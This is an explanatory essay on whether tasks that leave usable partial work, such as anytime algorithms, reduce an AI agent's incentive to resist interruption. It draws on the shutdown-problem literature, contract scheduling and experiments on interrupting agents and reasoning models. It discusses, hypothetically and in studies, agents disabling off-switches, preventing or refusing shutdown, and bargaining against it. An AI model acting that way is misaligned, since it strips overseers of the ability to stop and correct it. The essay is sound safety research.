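# Usable partial work and an AI agent's incentive to resist interruption

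## Why an agent might resist interruption, and the argument from usable partial work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which is broad enough to cover thermostats and nations. Many of today's AI agents are programs built on language models. Someone gives the program a job, such as fixing a software bug, and it reads files, runs commands and checks the results until it judges the job done.

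Sometimes a person needs to stop the agent sooner. The agent may have been given the wrong job or be doing damage, or somebody else may need the computer. An interruption is a stop, either a pause or a permanent shutdown, that comes from outside before the agent would have stopped by itself. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether an agent will go along with an interruption, and whether it will have done anything beforehand to make one less likely.

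An AI agent's incentive to resist interruption may depend partly on its task. A program that translates a long book chapter by chapter leaves something useful whenever it stops. A program that tries combinations on a locked safe has nothing to show for its work until the door opens. One line of argument holds that the translator loses little when someone stops it, so it has less reason to resist than the safe-cracker. Why either program would resist at all depends on its objective.

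An agent's objective is whatever its actions aim at. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. One common way to specify it is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Language-model agents fit this picture only loosely. A user types an instruction, but the model's training and any higher-level instructions also shape what it does, as Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Saying that an agent "wants" something is therefore shorthand. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, treats it as a description of behaviour, meaning that the agent acts as if it wanted something, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate.

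### The coffee argument

Russell's best-known illustration is a robot sent to fetch coffee. In the version from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Conitzer quotes at length, a sufficiently intelligent robot understands that it will fail if someone switches it off before it returns with the coffee. Staying on is therefore a step towards getting the coffee, just as finding the café is, and disabling the off-switch is one way to stay on. Russell has also put the argument on a lecture slide as a three-line syllogism, which concludes that the robot must disable the switch.

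The robot does not need to fear death to resist being switched off. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell credits Steve Omohundro with observing in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve themselves simply because they cannot achieve their objectives otherwise. Philosophers call this kind of reason instrumental, meaning that the agent has it only because staying on serves something else. Russell takes the observation to undercut Alan Turing's suggestion, made on the radio in 1951, that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

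Russell extends the reasoning beyond the coffee example to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and expects it to hold for "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer takes up the qualifier "more or less" and explores an exception, an AI whose primary goal is its own shutdown and which does useful work only as a second-best option.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the general argument. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would raise its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks the move from the first step to the second needs more support than it usually gets. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people prefer, and staying on could serve one goal without serving the whole set. To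 show that the agent is likely to preserve itself, one has to say what its goals are and how it weighs them. Thorstad's main target is a stronger claim, that agents on course to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. The argument from usable partial work can start from a weaker claim, that an agent with a job to finish has some reason, other things equal, to avoid a stop that would keep it from finishing.

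An agent may also have a reason to resist interruption but be unable to do so. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which people can shut down whenever they like because it does not know that they could and has no means of stopping them. One might try to keep more capable agents in the same position. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, leans this way. It argues that since nothing inside the agent can guarantee a stop, regulators should rely on permissions and external controls that work without its cooperation. The argument from usable partial work is instead about changing what the agent stands to lose, and so its incentive to resist, while leaving its abilities alone.

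### Complying with a stop and preventing one

An agent can resist interruption in at least two ways, and it can do either without the other. One is non-compliance, which means carrying on after a stop request arrives. The other is prevention, which means acting in advance so that the request never arrives or has no effect. Russell's robot engages in prevention when it disables its off-switch.

Thornley builds the difference into the definition of the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and (3) otherwise pursue their goals competently. In the formal model, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects people to press it with probability *g* (say, 30%). It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f* (say, 10%), or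 try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. Thornley assumes that the agent always shuts down immediately if someone presses the button.

Thornley proves that an agent will still reliably choose to prevent a press, and so take the 10%, if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press. The proof needs six conditions on the agent's preferences, by Thorstad's count. One is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with a button to get them. This first version of the model also assumes that tampering has no downside for the agent. That simplification will matter later.

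Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, used a more demanding definition than Thornley's. As Thorstad reports their conditions, an agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad's own definition replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and drops the ban on causing one. Thorstad's reason is that an agent about to do something catastrophic might rightly encourage people to stop it.

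Experiments usually measure compliance, which is easier to observe. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, insert a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded piece of work and see what the agent does next. The agent can stop, ask for a postponement or refuse, and it can first check whether the request carries a trusted operator's signature. Ignoring the request and issuing the next command also counts as non-compliance. Because the request is already there when the test begins, this design cannot show whether the agent would have tried to keep it from arriving.

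*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a much broader definition of resistance, which includes pleading, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt, recruiting the user to argue against the shutdown, asking for a backup copy, and even just stating a wish to avoid shutdown. A model can meet that definition through conversation alone. The argument about tasks concerns only attempts to prevent or delay an interruption, whether they come before or after the interruption is requested.

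### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is a prominent source for the idea that the structure of a task could itself make an AI system safer. Drexler expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, including ones that translate, design machine parts, and build new services, and he objects to picturing it as a single agent with open-ended goals. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

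Giving an agent bounded goals is supposed to remove its reason to preserve itself. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources, but holds that this is true only of goals with indefinite scope and duration. His standard example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence in front of it, and would be however intelligent the system became. Efforts to survive past the end of the sentence would use computing time without improving the translation. Drexler argues that if developers optimise the system for cost as well as quality, they will tend to eliminate such efforts, much as designing a car for racing eliminates room for passengers.

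Giving an agent a narrow subject does not by itself limit the resources it might use. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow subject, but "best possible" puts no limit on time or materials. Drexler therefore insists on limiting the resources as well as the topic, and on counting resource use as a cost.

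He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people could use services to build such agents. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that the bounds would survive competition. Ngo thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He worries most about the overseer, the service that would allocate work to all the others, because it would probably have to plan over very long periods.

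The coffee robot illustrates a more immediate difficulty. Fetching one cup of coffee is a bounded task that takes perhaps ten minutes, and the robot has no reason to stay switched on afterwards. But it does have a reason to stay on until it finishes, which was Russell's whole point. Shah acknowledges this in a parenthesis, saying that a service will not acquire the usual instrumental subgoals unless they help with the task before it reaches its bound. Boundedness therefore ends the incentive to stay on when the task ends, but something else about the task would have to weaken that incentive before then.

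### The argument from usable partial work

That something else might be the way a task's value is spread over the work. Fetching coffee is a completion-only task, one whose product is worth nothing until the last step is done. A robot that stops halfway back from the café has delivered no coffee at all. Russell's other example behaves differently. Calculating the digits of pi is an anytime task: its product is usable whenever work stops and tends to improve with more work. A machine that halts after a million digits leaves a million correct digits behind, and someone can use them. (Curing cancer is harder to place, since an abandoned research programme may leave valuable findings or none.)

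This is a separate matter from boundedness. The coffee errand is bounded and pays only at the end, while pi pays digit by digit and never runs out of digits. The translation of a long book is bounded and also pays as it goes. Russell treats coffee and pi alike because a machine working on either one can do no more of it once it is off. The argument from usable partial work starts from what separates them, which is how much remains after the machine goes off. In numbered form:

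1. Some tasks leave a usable product at any point where work stops.
2. An interruption of such a task therefore costs the agent little.
3. An agent that loses little from an interruption has little reason to resist it.

On this argument, tasks that yield usable partial work weaken the agent's incentive to resist interruption. An agent translating a book may still resist, but it has less reason to than it would if the translation had no value until the final page was finished.

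Premise 1 is about tasks and their products. If the translator stops after 200 of 300 pages, the publisher has 200 translated pages. A performance profile, the function that gives the value of the product for each time at which work might stop, can make the premise exact.

Premise 2 is about the agent rather than the product. An interruption leaves the banked value, which the work has already secured, but takes away the remaining value, which is what the agent still expects to gain by continuing, minus the effort and resources required. In the translator's case, the remaining value is the worth of the last 100 pages minus the effort and resources needed to produce them.

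Premise 2 depends on the unstated assumption that the agent's own objective credits partial work. The 200 pages are useful to the publisher, but they may not count toward that objective. Suppose the developers trained the translator with a reward that arrives only on delivery of the whole book. If it is interrupted at page 200, the publisher still has 200 good pages, but the agent has gained nothing by the measure that governs its behaviour and loses everything it was working for. The agent is in the same position as the coffee robot, even though translation is an anytime task. Russell describes reward functions of both kinds. In backgammon, the reward can be defined as zero at every move until the game ends, and then a single number between –192 and +192. For someone enjoying a garden, rewards come along the way, such as a positive one for smelling a rose and a negative one for pricking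 a finger.

How much the agent loses in premise 2 also depends on the kind of interruption. After a pause, the agent can resume its work and loses mainly time. If the coffee robot is held up in a corridor for ten minutes, it can still deliver the coffee, only cooler. After a permanent shutdown, the agent loses all of the remaining value. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* groups pausing, replacement, deletion and retirement together. That may be reasonable in a study of how models respond to the prospect of them, but an agent with a job to finish stands to lose very different amounts from each. Actual stop requests can leave the kind of interruption unclear. In one request, Biyani and colleagues tell the agent that an emergency elsewhere is preempting its task, but not whether the task will resume. In another, they tell it that the team has cancelled the task and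 will not merge its changes, which means the changes will never go into the shared software. The agent can lose more from this kind of cancellation than from a permanent shutdown that leaves the files in place, because the finished work is wasted too.

Premise 3 compares this loss with the effort and expected penalty of trying to prevent or delay the interruption. A translator with two pages left would gain little by disabling its off-switch, and might lose a good deal if people noticed. The premise has to cover both the decision to comply with a request and the decision to prevent one, which can come at different points in the work. An agent decides whether to comply when the request arrives, perhaps with most of the book done, but it can decide to prevent a request at any time, including the first minute of the job, when there are no usable pages yet.

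## Which tasks give a usable result whenever they stop

Premise 1 is that some tasks leave a usable product whenever work stops. Computer scientists have been writing programs for such tasks since the 1980s. They wanted robots and diagnostic systems to give reasonable answers even when nobody knew in advance how much computing time they would have.

### Anytime algorithms

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects arriving at irregular intervals on a conveyor belt. The robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt, and the longer it analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right. It has plenty of time for some objects, but less for those that arrive in a cluster or after the belt has sped up. A program that took exactly four seconds per image would have no answer for an object that allowed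 only three.

Dean and Boddy's remedy was a class of programs they named anytime algorithms. People can suspend and resume such a program with almost no overhead, or end it at any time and still get an answer. The answers improve in a well-behaved way the longer the program runs. Dean and Boddy think the behaviour of the answers sets these programs apart, since many ordinary programs can also pause and resume. Guessing a password, for example, is easy to pause and resume, but it isn't an anytime task because the user has nothing until the program finds the right password.

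In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) says that anytime algorithms let a system trade computation time against the quality of its results. He names signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and mobile robot control as fields that need this, because computing the best answer would take too long or not be worth the computation.

Some much older methods also fit the definition. Newton's method for finding a square root starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, so the latest estimate is available whenever the program is stopped. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the successive estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and the true value is about 1.414214.

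### Performance profiles

A performance profile, written Q(t), plots the value of the product against the stopping time t. Dean and Boddy sort programs by the shape of this graph, and four shapes cover most of what matters for premise 1.

Under diminishing returns, the value of the work rises steeply at first and then levels off. Someone cleaning a kitchen makes most of the difference in the first fifteen minutes and spends the last fifteen on the corners. Similarly, the first step of Newton's method removes about four fifths of the error, and later steps refine the result.

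When a task produces useful work at a constant rate, every hour adds as much as the one before. Picking apples is roughly like this, and so is running a program that converts ten thousand scanned pages into text. More precisely, the useful work grows in very small steps, since half a converted page is not much use.

When a task progresses in larger steps, its profile has long flat stretches. A driver with three parcels to deliver adds no value for the second customer until the parcel reaches the door, and then adds all of it at once. A route-planning program may find a passable route quickly and keep looking for shorter ones, but its result improves only when it finds one.

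Finally, value may stay at zero until the work is complete, as it does in a completion-only task. A bridge that reaches halfway across a river carries no traffic. A program searching for the key to an encrypted file leaves the file unreadable until it finds the key. Dean and Boddy call this "one-shot improvement" and remark that it is assumed in many scheduling problems, where each job takes a fixed time and yields nothing if stopped sooner.

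If the finished product is worth 100, early stops might leave the following values:

| Shape of profile | Stop at one quarter | Stop at one half | Stop at three quarters | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 44 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| Constant rate | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Three equal steps | 0 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Nothing until completion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

(The figures for diminishing returns come from one simple curve, Q = 100(1 − (1 − x)²), where x is the fraction of the full time that has gone by. Other curves that flatten out would give different numbers.)

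The profile depends on who wants the product as well as on the task. An engineer who needs the square root of 2 to six decimal places has no use for 1.5 or 1.4167, so for this engineer Newton's method is completion-only, with all the value arriving at the fourth step. The profile also depends on how the work is done. At the halfway point, a translator who polishes one chapter at a time has half of a good book, while one who drafts the whole book before revising it may have a complete but clumsy one. A publisher might be able to print only one of these, and it could be either.

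People usually measure profiles by averaging over many runs, and an average can look smooth when no single run is. Suppose a safe has 10,000 combinations and a program tries one per second in random order. The chance that the safe is open is 50% after 5,000 seconds and 75% after 7,500. Averaged over many safes, the value rises in a straight line, as it does for apple-picking, but the owner of a safe that is still shut has nothing. Dean and Boddy's robot raises the same problem, since each object ends up in the right bin or the wrong one and only the chance of getting it right improves gradually. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, which requires something usable at each stop.

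### What a stopped task leaves behind

Dean and Boddy require only that a stopped program return "some answer", which is an easy requirement to meet. In their notation, even an unfinished procedure returns a null reaction, meaning that the robot does nothing and gains nothing. Premise 1 requires an answer that its recipient can use. This is separate from whether another worker could continue from where the first one stopped, and work can meet one condition without the other.

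Partial work can help a successor even when the owner cannot use it. If the program has tried 6,000 of the safe's 10,000 combinations without success, the owner cannot get at the contents, but a second program with the list of failures has at most 4,000 left to try. The reverse can be true of a chess program. A player who stops it can make the move it currently rates best, but if the program discards its record of the positions it has examined, another program has to start the search again.

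To be usable, partial work often also has to show which parts are done. If someone stops an agent after it has checked 50 of a report's 80 references, the editor has 30 left to check if the agent marked each one as it went, but otherwise cannot rely on any of them.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long tasks on websites, argues that agents should be interruptible partly because users like to examine partial results, correct errors they have spotted, or revise the goal. But these agents also change things on the websites as they work, so a user who stops one may find a half-filled order as well as a partial result.

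In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had an AI agent start on 75 real software problems that would each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They stopped it at set moments: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Of the 181 resulting stopping points, 110 left a problem that still needed work. At 61, the code already passed the official tests. At the other 10, the agent had broken something that used to work, so the value of partial work can fall below zero.

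So at the 110 unfinished points there was output, in the form of changed files, but no working fix. A user who cares only about passing the tests would see a task close to completion-only. (One should not read the 61 as the chance that a random stop finds the job done, because KC and Budathoki chose moments tied to edits and tests.)

Other agents then took over, sometimes with the files alone and sometimes with a log or notes from the first agent. When the successor was the same model as the first agent, Qwen, it needed a median of 99 recorded actions and observations with the files alone, 41 with the full log, and 55 with a short structured note. The note listed things such as which files had changed, what the tests had shown and what was still uncertain. Successors with only the files had the most trouble when the first agent had stopped after reacting to a failed test, because they could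 see that a file had changed but not which failure had prompted the change.

The notes saved successors effort more reliably than they helped them fix the problems. At the 110 unfinished points, successors given only the files solved between 14% and 24% of the problems, depending on the model, and the best form of handover raised this to between 24% and 28%. All four forms of handover included the same half-finished files, so the comparison measures how much a record of the work helps a successor, but not how well a successor would have done by starting again from the original code.

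Restarting may not be possible. *Do Not Restart* (2026) considers handovers between models when some of the work has already had effects outside the program. It describes the successor as inheriting fixed progress and open work. If the first model has made a payment and the invoice still needs attention, a successor that treats the job as new could pay twice. The partial work is worth continuing in this case, and may have to be continued, even though it isn't a usable product.

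For premise 1, a partial result is usable if the recipient can use it. An agent might also lose less from an interruption if somebody else can finish the job, but only if its objective gives it credit for jobs that others finish.

### Contract algorithms and the doubling method

A cook needs to know how much time is available before choosing between a stew, which takes an hour, and an omelette, which takes ten minutes. More time allows a better meal, but if someone stops the stew after ten minutes, the meat is undercooked and the cook has nothing to serve, even though there was enough time to make an omelette.

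Programs like this are called contract algorithms, a term from Russell and Zilberstein's *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991). A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and delivers a result once that time is up. If someone stops it earlier, the result may be meaningless. An interruptible algorithm doesn't need its running time set in advance. Programmers still write contract algorithms because these tend to use simpler data structures and are easier to build and maintain, as Angelopoulos and Kamali explain in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020).

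Russell and Zilberstein also proposed a general way to make an interruptible system out of a contract algorithm. Run it with a budget of one minute, then start again with two minutes, then four, then eight, and so on, always keeping the result of the last run that finished. If someone stops the system, that result is the answer. (Nothing usable exists during the first minute, so the usual analysis assumes that no stop comes before the first run ends.)

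The repeated runs cost time. The worst moment for a stop is just before a run finishes:

| Budget of the run | Finishes at minute | Result in hand just before that | Elapsed time divided by that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1-minute result | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2-minute result | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4-minute result | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8-minute result | 3.875 |

Just before minute 15, the system has spent seven minutes completing the 1-, 2- and 4-minute runs and almost eight on a run that has produced nothing yet. If it stops then, the user gets the result of the 4-minute run. If the user had known the stop would come at minute 15, a single run could have used all 15 minutes. In general, the run with budget 2ᵏ finishes at minute 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and until then the best result comes from the run with budget 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio of that finishing time to the smaller budget is 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches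 4 as k grows but never reaches it.

The same arithmetic shows why the method can need up to four times as long. Suppose the user wants a result at least as good as a run of slightly more than four minutes would give. The 4-minute run falls just short, so the user has to wait for the 8-minute run, which ends at minute 15. The ratio is much lower if the stop comes just after a run finishes. At minute 15, the user has an 8-minute result, so the ratio is a little under 2.

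Doubling the budget for each new run gives a worst-case ratio of 4, and no schedule of any kind improves on that if the stop can come at any moment. Angelopoulos and Kamali give the worst-case ratio for budgets that grow by any factor *a* as a²/(a − 1), which is lowest at *a* = 2. Tripling the budget each time gives 4.5, because a stop can waste a very long last run. Growing it by half each time also gives 4.5, because the system spends too long on runs that later ones replace. Tenfold growth gives about 11. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only ones that reach 4, under very mild assumptions.

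Knowing something about when the stop will come helps a great deal. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that bring the factor down to 2 when a prediction of the stopping time is correct, while keeping the guarantee of 4 when it is wrong. These schedules scale the budgets so that a run ends exactly at the predicted moment. If people expect a stop at minute 60, the system can arrange for a 30-minute run to end then. But a stop at minute 59 would leave only the previous 15-minute result, and the factor would be back near 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali suggest ending the run a little before the predicted time. If it ends at minute 54, the system has a 27-minute result at minute 60, a factor of about 2.2, and can tolerate a stop up to six minutes early. They also mention earlier work on a "grace period" that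 lets the current run finish after the stop request arrives.

Doubling makes an anytime system only in a coarse sense, because the result improves only when a run finishes, at minutes 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The method breaks one long completion-only job into a series of them. A stop at minute 14 throws away seven minutes of work on the 8-minute run, which would have improved the result one minute later. Each run is also slightly longer than all the earlier runs combined, so the improvements get further apart and the current run always makes up a large part of the whole job.

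The doubling schedule also works only for tasks that can be done less well in less time. Suppose the coffee robot, whose errand takes ten minutes, adopted it. The robot would set out with budgets of one, two, four and eight minutes, turn back empty-handed each time, and finally deliver the coffee after 25 minutes. Anyone who stopped it earlier would have no coffee at all. Doubling helps when a program needs to know its deadline, but it does not make partial work useful when only the finished product has any value. A system also cannot safely repeat a task that changes the world with every pass, such as paying an invoice.

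### Stopping language models in mid-reasoning

Some language models write out a long reasoning trace before they give an answer. Nobody designed the trace to be useful halfway through, so it is a good place to look for unplanned anytime behaviour. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested for this behaviour on programming problems and on mathematics, from school problems to the AIME, a hard American competition. Their main results come from three fairly small models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the interfaces to commercial models do not let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

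The researchers let a model finish a problem and measured the length of its trace. They then cut the trace at set fractions, from 10% to 90%, and made the model continue from the cut. A hard interrupt inserts a marker that closes the reasoning, so the model has to answer. A stricter version also inserts the beginning of the answer in the required format. A soft interrupt is a request to hurry that sets no limit on further reasoning.

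Under hard interrupts, accuracy rose for most combinations of model and problem set the later the reasoning was cut off. Wu and colleagues describe the models as behaving "almost like anytime models". One exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on programming problems after a late cut than when it finished its reasoning.

The early part of the curve overstates the quality of the partial work. After early hard stops on the harder problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming problems, the extra reasoning went into the code comments. In mathematics, the stricter interrupt shortened the answers but also made them less accurate. So an answer given after 30% of the usual reasoning may rest on much more than that. An accurate Q(t) would count the reasoning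 in the answer as time, which would make the curve start lower or rise later.

Even when the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to reason very tersely and then stopped it at 30% of its trace, its answers were 1.4 times the usual length on the AIME and more than six times the usual length on programming.

Requests to hurry caused a different failure. The models did about as well as before on easy problems, but on the AIME and the programming problems, Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as a model ending its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space for text. The word describes the pattern of output and does not imply that the model feels anything.

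One of their examples is a lottery problem in which a player picks four numbers out of ten. It asks for the probability that all four match, given that at least two do. GPT-OSS had correctly worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two numbers, and that only one of those matches all four. It was double-checking the 115 when the request to hurry arrived. It then wrote out the solution, with 115 in the right place, but gave the final probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115. Almost all the work was done and correct before the error in the final answer, which suggests that whether partial work is usable can depend on how it is finished as well as on how much of it is done.

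Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, made similar cuts at fixed lengths and compared kinds of task. They scored travel itineraries by the fraction of requirements met, such as the number of cities and the days in each, and scored AIME answers as right or wrong. With ordinary prompting, Grok-3 scored 74.7% on itineraries at the largest budget and 66.8% averaged over all budgets, so stopping early lowered its score only a little. On the AIME, it scored 24% at the largest budget and 11% on average. This is roughly what one would expect if a partial itinerary is already worth something and a partial proof or calculation is not.

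The pattern does not hold for every model. GPT-oss-20B did worse on the AIME at the largest budget (16.5%) than on average (22.7%), and several other models also scored lower with more reasoning on at least one kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues' Anytime Index does not show these drops because it uses the best score reached so far at each budget. The index is the area under that curve, as a fraction of the largest area possible. Users usually cannot tell which of several successive answers was best, so the raw scores better indicate the quality of the answer they would have if the model were stopped.

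They also found that prompting can change the profile. They gave each model examples of good and poor partial reasoning of the same length, without further training. GPT-oss-120B's itinerary score, averaged over all budgets, rose from 37.9% to 76.7%. This supports treating the profile as partly a matter of design, at least for tasks like this one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

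The problem with averages applies to both studies. Each AIME answer is right or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the curve is smooth only because they average over many attempts and problems. When accuracy rises from 40% to 60% as the cut moves later, the user gets a complete answer that is more likely to be correct, not a larger part of an answer. That can be useful, particularly if the answer is easy to check, but it is closer to the safe than to the translated book. Only the itineraries, which can meet some fraction of their requirements, give much support to premise 1 for a single stopped job.

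Wu and colleagues also changed the problem partway through, which tests whether a model can continue from its own partial work. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late, and in many failures, especially in mathematics, the model treated the correction as possibly not genuine. Performance improved when a short note confirmed that the user had sent the correction. With that note, GPT-OSS used at most 110% of the reasoning it would have needed on programming problems without any change, so it had reused most of its earlier work.

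These experiments measure the quality of what a stopped model leaves, not its willingness to stop. The researchers cut the reasoning off in single-question tests with no tools, and the model had no way to prevent it. Reasoning leakage comes closest to non-compliance, because the instructions told the model to stop reasoning if the user asked for a solution. But a model trained to reason before answering may do so wherever it can, even with no incentive to continue. Wu and colleagues suggest training future models on simulated interruptions, which could improve the answers and would also change what the model is rewarded for.

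## What an interruption costs the agent at each stage of a task

Premise 2 is that an agent loses little when a task with usable partial results is interrupted. To test it, suppose for now that the agent's objective is the value of the product, Q(t), minus the cost of the work. This assumption favours the premise, since some agents' objectives assign no value to partial work.

### Banked value and remaining value

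An agent could be given either of two ten-hour jobs. In the porting job, it rewrites a program for a new operating system, and nothing runs until the last piece is in place. In the scanning job, it converts a stack of scanned pages into text at a steady rate. Either finished product is worth 100, and the agent subtracts 4 for each hour's effort and resources.

Suppose someone stops the scanning agent at hour 5, when it has banked 50. If it had carried on, it would have kept that 50 and gained another 50, at a cost of 20 for the last five hours. The interruption therefore costs it 30. The banked 50 makes no difference to this figure because the agent has it either way, and the same goes for the 20 it has already spent. If the hourly cost is c, interrupting at time t a job that would end at time T costs the agent

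[Q(T) − cT] − [Q(t) − ct] = [Q(T) − Q(t)] − c(T − t)

The right-hand side is the remaining value. An agent that had banked a million on earlier jobs would lose the same 30.

It is tempting to think that a stopped translator with 200 good pages has lost little because it has so much. But the 200 pages matter to the loss only because they are no longer among the pages still to do. Here is the remaining value at three points in the example, with a diminishing-returns job added for comparison:

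| Job | At the start | At hour 5 | At hour 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting (completion-only) | 60 | 80 | 96 |
| Scanning (constant rate) | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Diminishing returns | 64 | 9 | 0 |

The porting agent has more to lose from an interruption the longer it works, because less of the cost remains while the whole 100 is still to come. At hour 9, it needs only one more hour, at a cost of 4, to get the full 100. The scanning agent has less to lose the longer it works, and the difference between the two agents' potential losses always equals what the scanning agent has banked.

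The diminishing-returns job follows the curve from the earlier table of profile shapes. The ninth hour would add 3 and cost 4, so the agent stops by itself after eight hours with a product worth 96 and can't be interrupted at hour 9.

At the start, none of the agents has produced any usable work, so an agent stopped immediately loses the full net value of the job. The scanning agent loses as much as the porting agent, and the agent with diminishing returns loses slightly more. The structure of the task greatly affects the size of the loss late in the job but has almost no effect at the start.

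Jobs that progress in larger steps fall in between. Suppose a ten-hour delivery round has three equally valuable parcels, evenly spaced. The remaining value starts at 60, rises to 73 just before the first delivery, and drops to 40 just after it. It then rises to 53 before the second delivery and drops to 20 after it, and rises to 33 before the third and drops to zero after it. If someone can choose when to interrupt such an agent, the agent loses least just after a delivery.

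The cancellation requires that the agent value each additional unit equally, however many it already has. If the scanning agent's objective were only to reach 50, it would lose nothing at hour 5. The cancellation also requires that an interruption leave the banked value unchanged, which it may not. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers using coding agents, found that people kept only about 65% of the code their agents had produced. If users are more likely to throw away half-finished work than finished work, the agent can also lose some of the value it seemed to have banked when it is stopped.

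### A stop that could come at any time

An agent deciding at the start of a task whether to prevent an interruption usually doesn't know when one would come. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be stopped in each minute that it is still running, at a rate of λ per hour. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that the probability that the agent is still running after t hours is then e^(−λt).

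To find the expected loss, divide the job into very short intervals. Between t and t + dt, the product gains Q′(t)dt in value, where Q′(t) is the rate at which value is arriving. The agent misses that gain if a stop has already come, which has probability 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up the missed gains over the whole job gives

Expected loss = ∫₀ᵀ Q′(t)(1 − e^(−λt)) dt

This formula doesn't account for effort. It agrees with the earlier approach, because integrating by parts turns it into the average of Q(T) − Q(t) over the times when a stop might come.

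In a completion-only task, all the value arrives at T, so the expected fraction lost is the chance of a stop before then, 1 − e^(−λT). If value accrues at a constant rate, the expected fraction lost is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). For diminishing returns, we use a curve that levels off more sharply than the one above, with Q proportional to 1 − e^(−5t/T). An agent on this curve has 92% of the final value by the halfway point.

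The results depend only on λT, the average number of stops that would arrive during the time the job takes:

| λT | Completion-only | Constant rate | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 50% |

When the risk is small, the expected loss is roughly λ multiplied by the average time at which the value arrives. That average is T for completion-only, T/2 for a constant rate and about T/5 for this diminishing-returns curve, so the losses in the row for 0.1 are close to 10%, 5% and 2%. When stops are frequent, even an agent with steeply diminishing returns can expect to lose a lot.

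Counting effort widens the gap, since a stopped agent saves the effort it would have spent. With λT at 0.1, the porting agent expects to lose 7.6 of its 60 and the scanning agent only 2.9. The two agents would lose equally from an immediate stop, but the porting agent would gain more than twice as much from removing a risk spread over the whole job. Even in the first minute, then, the scanning agent has less reason to prevent interruptions, provided they are likely to come later.

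*SWE-chat* suggests realistic values for λT. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns (a turn is the agent's work on one prompt), which corresponds to a λT of about 0.04 to 0.05. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so for most turns the choice of structure affects only a few percent of a very small job.

Longer jobs could face a much higher risk of interruption. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. If every 20 seconds carried the same risk as a typical turn, λT for 55 minutes would be around 6 or higher, and a completion-only job would almost never finish. This estimate is probably too high, because users may spot many mistakes early and then leave the agent alone. These interruptions are also mild, since a user who stops a turn can prompt the agent to continue.

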